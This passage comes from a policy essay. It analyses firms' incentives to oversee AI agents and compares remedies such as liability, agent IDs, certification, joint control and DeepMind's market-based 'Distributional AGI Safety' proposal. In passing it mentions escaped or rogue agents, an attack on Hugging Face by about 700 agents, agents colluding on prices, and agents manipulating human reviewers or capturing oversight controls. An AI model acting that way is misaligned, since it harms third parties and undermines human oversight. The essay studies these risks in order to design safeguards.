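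A government could require review. If the firm complies by giving the job to an overworked clerk who prevents a tenth of the harm, the rule prevents 10 of harm at a cost of 20. Liability can't make that kind of review worthwhile either, because even a firm certain to pay for all the harm would spend 20 to save 10. But liability might make the firm switch the agent off. If the agent earns 50 a year and the firm expects to pay 64, the firm will switch it off, which is the right result because the agent does 100 of harm. With the better tools, the agent's total cost to everyone falls to 40, which is less than it earns, so it is worth keeping.

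Competition enters the model through *c*. Suppose 8 of the 20 is business lost to rivals that skip review. If those rivals had to review their agents too, the cost would fall to 12, and ordinary review would pay for itself once *p* passed about 16%.

### Why the chance of paying may be low

A firm pays for harm to others only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the firm and obtains compensation. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%, the probability *p* that the firm pays is 10%. Perfect tracing would raise *p* to 25%, while certain compensation after a successful trace would raise it to 20%. Neither change alone would make the firm pay for ordinary review, which costs 20, but both together would, because they raise *p* to 50%.

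Nobody seems to have measured these chances for AI agents, but legal commentators think the last one is low. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, yet experts say that American law may not cover rogue agents. If those experts are right, the policy depends on lawsuits that victims may lose.

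Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would raise *p* for intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, but would do little for someone whose agent-approved loan was a mistake.

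### Where the model fails

The model assumes that a firm can prevent harm by reviewing its own agent. When harm comes from the interaction of agents that each do what their owners want, the reviewer has nothing to correct. *e* is then zero, so the firm saves nothing by reviewing, however likely it is to have to pay for the harm.

Pricing software is a worse case because the seller profits from the customers' loss. Competition law mostly punishes agreements, and programs that only monitor one another's prices may not have made one. To prevent this kind of harm, someone has to change the conditions under which the agents interact, for instance by charging for risky behaviour or pausing the market.

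### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changes | Explanation it answers | Who must adopt it | What it needs from other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better checks and monitors | Raise *e*, lower *c* | Delegation | One firm | A reason to protect outsiders |
| Human approval | Raises *e* if reviewers have time | Delegation | One firm | Workload limits that bind rivals too |
| Agent identity | Makes tracing likelier | Delegation, and partly incentives | Agents' owners and the sites they visit | Liability, or a power to exclude |
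| Regulation and standards | Penalise carelessness, reduce the business lost by being careful | Incentives, and delegation if they require tools that work | Legislature and regulator | Reliable tests |
| Liability | Raises *p* | Incentives | Courts or legislature | Tracing, and precautions that work |
| Insurance | Turns future losses into a premium | Incentives | Insurers, and usually a legislature | Liability, and visible precautions |
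| Compute limits and treaties | Reduce the gain from racing | Incentives | States that control chips | Verification |
| Joint control of a system | Gives more people power to stop it | Delegation, and incentives for harm to members | Everyone who shares the system | A reason for the leader to share |
| Identity with liability | Raises *p* and helps people stop agents | Both, if one agent is at fault | Legislature, owners and sites | Affordable review |
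| Certification for market access | Makes carelessness cost business | Both, if the certifier is competent | Platforms and a regulator | Reliable tests, and liability |
| Commitments between agents | Make caution conditional on others' caution | Incentives among those who sign | All the main competitors | Faithful agents, and verification |
| Market rules for agents | Charge for risk, pause dangerous activity | Both | Whoever runs the market, and its users | Nearly all of the above |

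Several of these classifications are open to dispute. Better checks might also answer the incentive explanation, since customers want agents that work, but Chan and colleagues are unsure that the market will supply enough oversight. They point out that social media companies have not offered users finer controls over sensational content, and that such controls might reduce advertising revenue. AI companies that earn money from each purchase an agent makes could likewise be reluctant to let users limit those purchases.

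A law that requires human approval belongs with the delegation remedies unless it also requires tests of the review's quality. It could count as an incentive remedy because it binds every competitor, but it rewards a firm for having a reviewer, and the firm gains nothing extra if the reviewer catches mistakes.

Identity is harder to assign to one explanation. Chan and colleagues think it can both help agents cooperate and help people deal with harm, whereas they see commitment devices as useful mainly for cooperation and rollbacks mainly against misuse and misalignment. They have a good case, because a shop that recognises a careless owner can turn away that owner's agents without going to court. But this only punishes harm that shops notice and care about. It also fails if the owner can return under a new name, so the ID has to lead to a verified person or company.

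Insurers may improve oversight by inspecting their customers, but only for harm that can lead to a claim. A limit on computing power could also help with delegation by giving researchers time to learn how to control AI systems. They would still have to do the research, and existing agents would be no easier to control in the meantime.

A single law can address both explanations by combining several remedies. The draft SAFE AI Act combines government tests, human oversight and liability to third parties. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for autonomous AI, called for more study of such combinations.

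### Mandatory identity with liability

Srinivasan (2026) argues that policymakers should require infrastructure for tracing agents before harm forces courts to improvise. An agent can hire other agents, which may behave in ways nobody considered when designing the original system. This fits poorly with the usual assumption in discussions of liability that one company builds a system, another deploys it and a user directs it.

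The simplest combined remedy would be a law requiring every agent that spends money or signs in to an account to have a verified owner, who would be liable by default. If the supplier was at fault instead, the owner could recover the damages from it. Victims would have someone to sue, and owners would have a reason to supervise their agents. Site operators would also know whom to contact when an agent misbehaved.

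The Hugging Face attack shows why compensation depends more on identifying an agent's owner than on identifying the agent. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. If all of them led back to OpenAI, Hugging Face would not need to establish what each one did. It would need individual IDs to block some agents and let others through. But this remedy suits agents doing ordinary business better than escaped ones, which may present no ID.

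Default liability can also put the cost on the wrong party. *Acting with AI* (2026) criticises the habit of assigning all responsibility either to the person who gave the instruction or to the company that built the system. A small shop can limit its agent's spending, but it cannot repair a flaw in the model. If the shop pays for the harm that flaw causes and its contract prevents it from recovering the money from the developer, the developer has little reason to fix the model. The law would therefore have to protect the shop's right to recover that money.

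### Certification tied to market access

Certification can influence a firm even when its victims never find out who harmed them. Suppose access to a large shopping site is worth 30 to the firm in the model, and the site admits only certified agents. Proper review costs 20 and prevents half of the harm. A perfunctory version costs 5 and prevents a tenth. If the certifier cannot tell them apart, the firm's net gains compared with no review are:

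| | Proper review | Perfunctory review |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate required, *p* = 0.1 | −10.5 | −3.1 |
| No certificate required, *p* = 0.6 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Certificate required, *p* = 0.1 | 19.5 | 26.9 |
| Certificate required, *p* = 0.6 | 42 | 31.4 |

A firm that is unlikely to pay for harm will get its certificate with a perfunctory review, unless the certifier would reject one. A firm that is likely to pay will choose a proper review anyway. So certification can work without liability, but only if the certifier reliably rejects perfunctory reviews.

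In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu model a similar arrangement for agents that use a customer's existing account. The agents' makers invest too little if a platform can ban agents at will, because it could shut them out after they have spent the money, and they invest too little in safety if customers can send in any agent they like. The proposed compromise requires the platform to admit any agent whose risk is below a published limit and allows it to refuse all others.

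In the model, risk falls as the maker invests more, but each further reduction costs more than the last. For example, if the risk is 12 divided by (1 + investment), meeting a limit of 3 takes an investment of 3, and meeting a limit of 1 takes 11. A lax limit leaves too much risk, but makers may decide not to seek certification if the limit is strict. When the limit requires more than a maker would otherwise spend, the maker invests just enough to meet it. Liability could give the maker a reason to invest more.

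Poor measurement raises the cost of certification. Suppose the certifier's estimate of risk has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and an agent must have a 95% chance of passing. To satisfy a limit of 3, its true risk must be below about 1.4, which takes an investment of nearly 8, compared with 3 if the estimate were exact. Better tests would make certification cheaper for careful firms. Zhang and Xu also want appeals for agents that are wrongly failed, and monitoring, liability and suspension for those that are wrongly passed. Without published standards and fair review, a platform could use certification to keep competitors out.

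Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would try something close to this. It would make large platforms admit registered agents that act for consumers. Under the June draft, as summarised in his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would register agents' providers, could authorise independent certifiers, and could strike off providers that broke the rules. An agent could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent. The registry would also help establish who owns an agent, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*.

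This would answer much of the delegation explanation, and losing access to every large platform would be a serious penalty. But the agent's main duties are to its user, and an agent that exploits a seller's mistake for its user might satisfy them. The draft addresses harm to businesses and the government only by telling the FTC to develop proposals. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who pays when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority, for instance by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected. The draft also lets users have their agent's records deleted, which could remove the evidence a victim needs.

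### Enforceable commitments between agents

Commitments between agents directly address the fear of being the only careful competitor. Chan and colleagues imagine future agents that run AI companies and promise not to build systems above certain capabilities without adequate safeguards if others promise the same. The agents could use an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Kickstarter works this way, since backers pay only if a project reaches its funding target.

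Such a contract, like the conditional commitment that Kosoy suggested, spares a developer the risk of being cautious alone. Agreement is harder to reach with more signatories. If the contract takes effect only when all ten developers in an industry sign, any one of them can block it. If nine are enough, each developer may hope that the other nine will sign and leave it free to race ahead.

Software can enforce a promise to pay money, but it needs reliable information about the world to enforce a promise about safety. A program can't verify on its own whether a developer ran its tests honestly. An owner might also escape a commitment by switching off the agent that made it. Such commitments therefore still need inspectors, deposits and courts.

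Commitments may even make a delegation failure worse. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent could misunderstand its user and commit money to a project the user opposes. An ordinary mistake of that kind might be reversible, but commitments are meant to be hard to reverse. Two sellers' agents could also use the same technology to bind each other to high prices, and a program might enforce the deal even though a court would refuse. Commitments therefore address the incentive explanation only among those who sign, and they are safe only if the agents are faithful.

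### Systems under joint control

Joint control can change incentives without a court by giving people who would be harmed a share in the decisions. Suppose the firm in the model shares control of its agent with people who bear 45 of the 90 in outside harm, and the group counts all its members' losses equally. The harm to those in control rises from 10 to 55. Ordinary review now saves them at least 27.5, so they pay the 20 for it even if *p* is zero. This holds as long as the new members bear more than a third of the outside harm.

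Who shares control of an AI system therefore matters more than how many do. Ten rival sellers that jointly controlled a pricing system would be a cartel. A hospital that shared control of its scheduling agent with patients and nurses would be more likely to notice harm and care about it. German law offers a partial precedent for giving affected people a say. It generally requires companies with more than 2,000 employees to give workers half the seats on the supervisory board, though shareholders can usually choose the chair, who can break a tie.

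A firm that profits from harming outsiders will not voluntarily share control with them. Most joint control arrangements would need a law, a powerful customer or a developer that expects to lose the race. Outsiders scattered across many countries would also struggle to choose a representative. Joint control therefore seems most promising when a few identifiable groups bear most of the harm.

### The market rules in *Distributional AGI Safety*

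None of these combinations deals well with agents that are individually faultless but do harm together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) centres on this problem. The five Google DeepMind researchers, three of whom also wrote *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a network of more limited agents rather than a single system. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trend and a fourth write the report. Testing each agent alone would not show what the group could do.

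Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another inside controlled markets, protected by four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need an ID tied to a verified legal owner. An agent would have to post a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or an insurance pool.

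These rules would raise *p* in the firm's model. Registration would make tracing nearly certain, and a large enough bond would ensure that the money was there. If the chance of noticing the harm stayed at 50%, *p* could rise from 10% to nearly 50%. The bond would not help when nobody was negligent, but other parts of the plan don't depend on fault:

- Agents would pay for the costs they impose on others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text 95% the same as existing entries would pay a high fee, because the clutter would make everyone's searches slower and less accurate.
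- A small charge on each interaction would discourage agents from making thousands of automated offers or probing one another for weaknesses.
- Circuit breakers would slow particular agents, or pause all non-essential activity, when warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions appeared.

A fee would solve the earlier problem of the ten trading firms, in which each firm without a $2 million brake added $10 million of expected harm. Charging every firm without a brake $10 million a year would make all ten buy one, and no court would have to divide the blame after a crash. Warner's draft has a modest version of this idea, which would let platforms charge agents that make excessive requests, such as checking a price thousands of times an hour.

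The fee is hard to set. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people cannot always estimate the risk of a complex task in advance, and that duplicate data is sometimes useful. A fee on trading would also miss harm that takes the form of high prices, so they propose looking for patterns of collusion among supposedly independent agents. To stop agents from staying just below a known trigger, the plan would keep some triggers secret and change them, but this would make it harder for honest firms to know what to avoid.

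They also want liability for groups of agents, and compare it to company law, under which a firm can be liable instead of its individual employees. The comparison works for a fleet with one owner but is less convincing for a loose network of agents with many owners. A company has a name, managers and assets, and the network has none of these unless the market's rules create them.

The boundary between the agents' market and the real economy is another problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents must eventually affect the economy outside it, but that an open boundary always carries some risk of letting a crisis spread. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring human approval at the boundary, but admit that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

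Firms also need a reason to enter the controlled market, since careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues would give careful agents certificates that let them charge more, but customers are unlikely to pay extra for a stranger's safety. A government would probably have to require firms to use the market for dangerous tasks, and countries would have to cooperate so that the riskiest agents did not move to a less strict market abroad.

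The four layers, like several overseers of one agent, give much less protection if they share weaknesses, as they might if the agents and the AI overseers run on similar models. The plan answers both explanations in principle, but many of its measures still need development and testing, so no one has yet shown that it can do so in practice.

Whoever runs the register, the bonds and the circuit breakers would have great power over everyone who depends on them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network of agents, could capture these controls and use them against their purpose. Dividing control among several independent bodies would make capture harder, but if all of them had to agree before halting the market, any one of them could delay a halt in an emergency.
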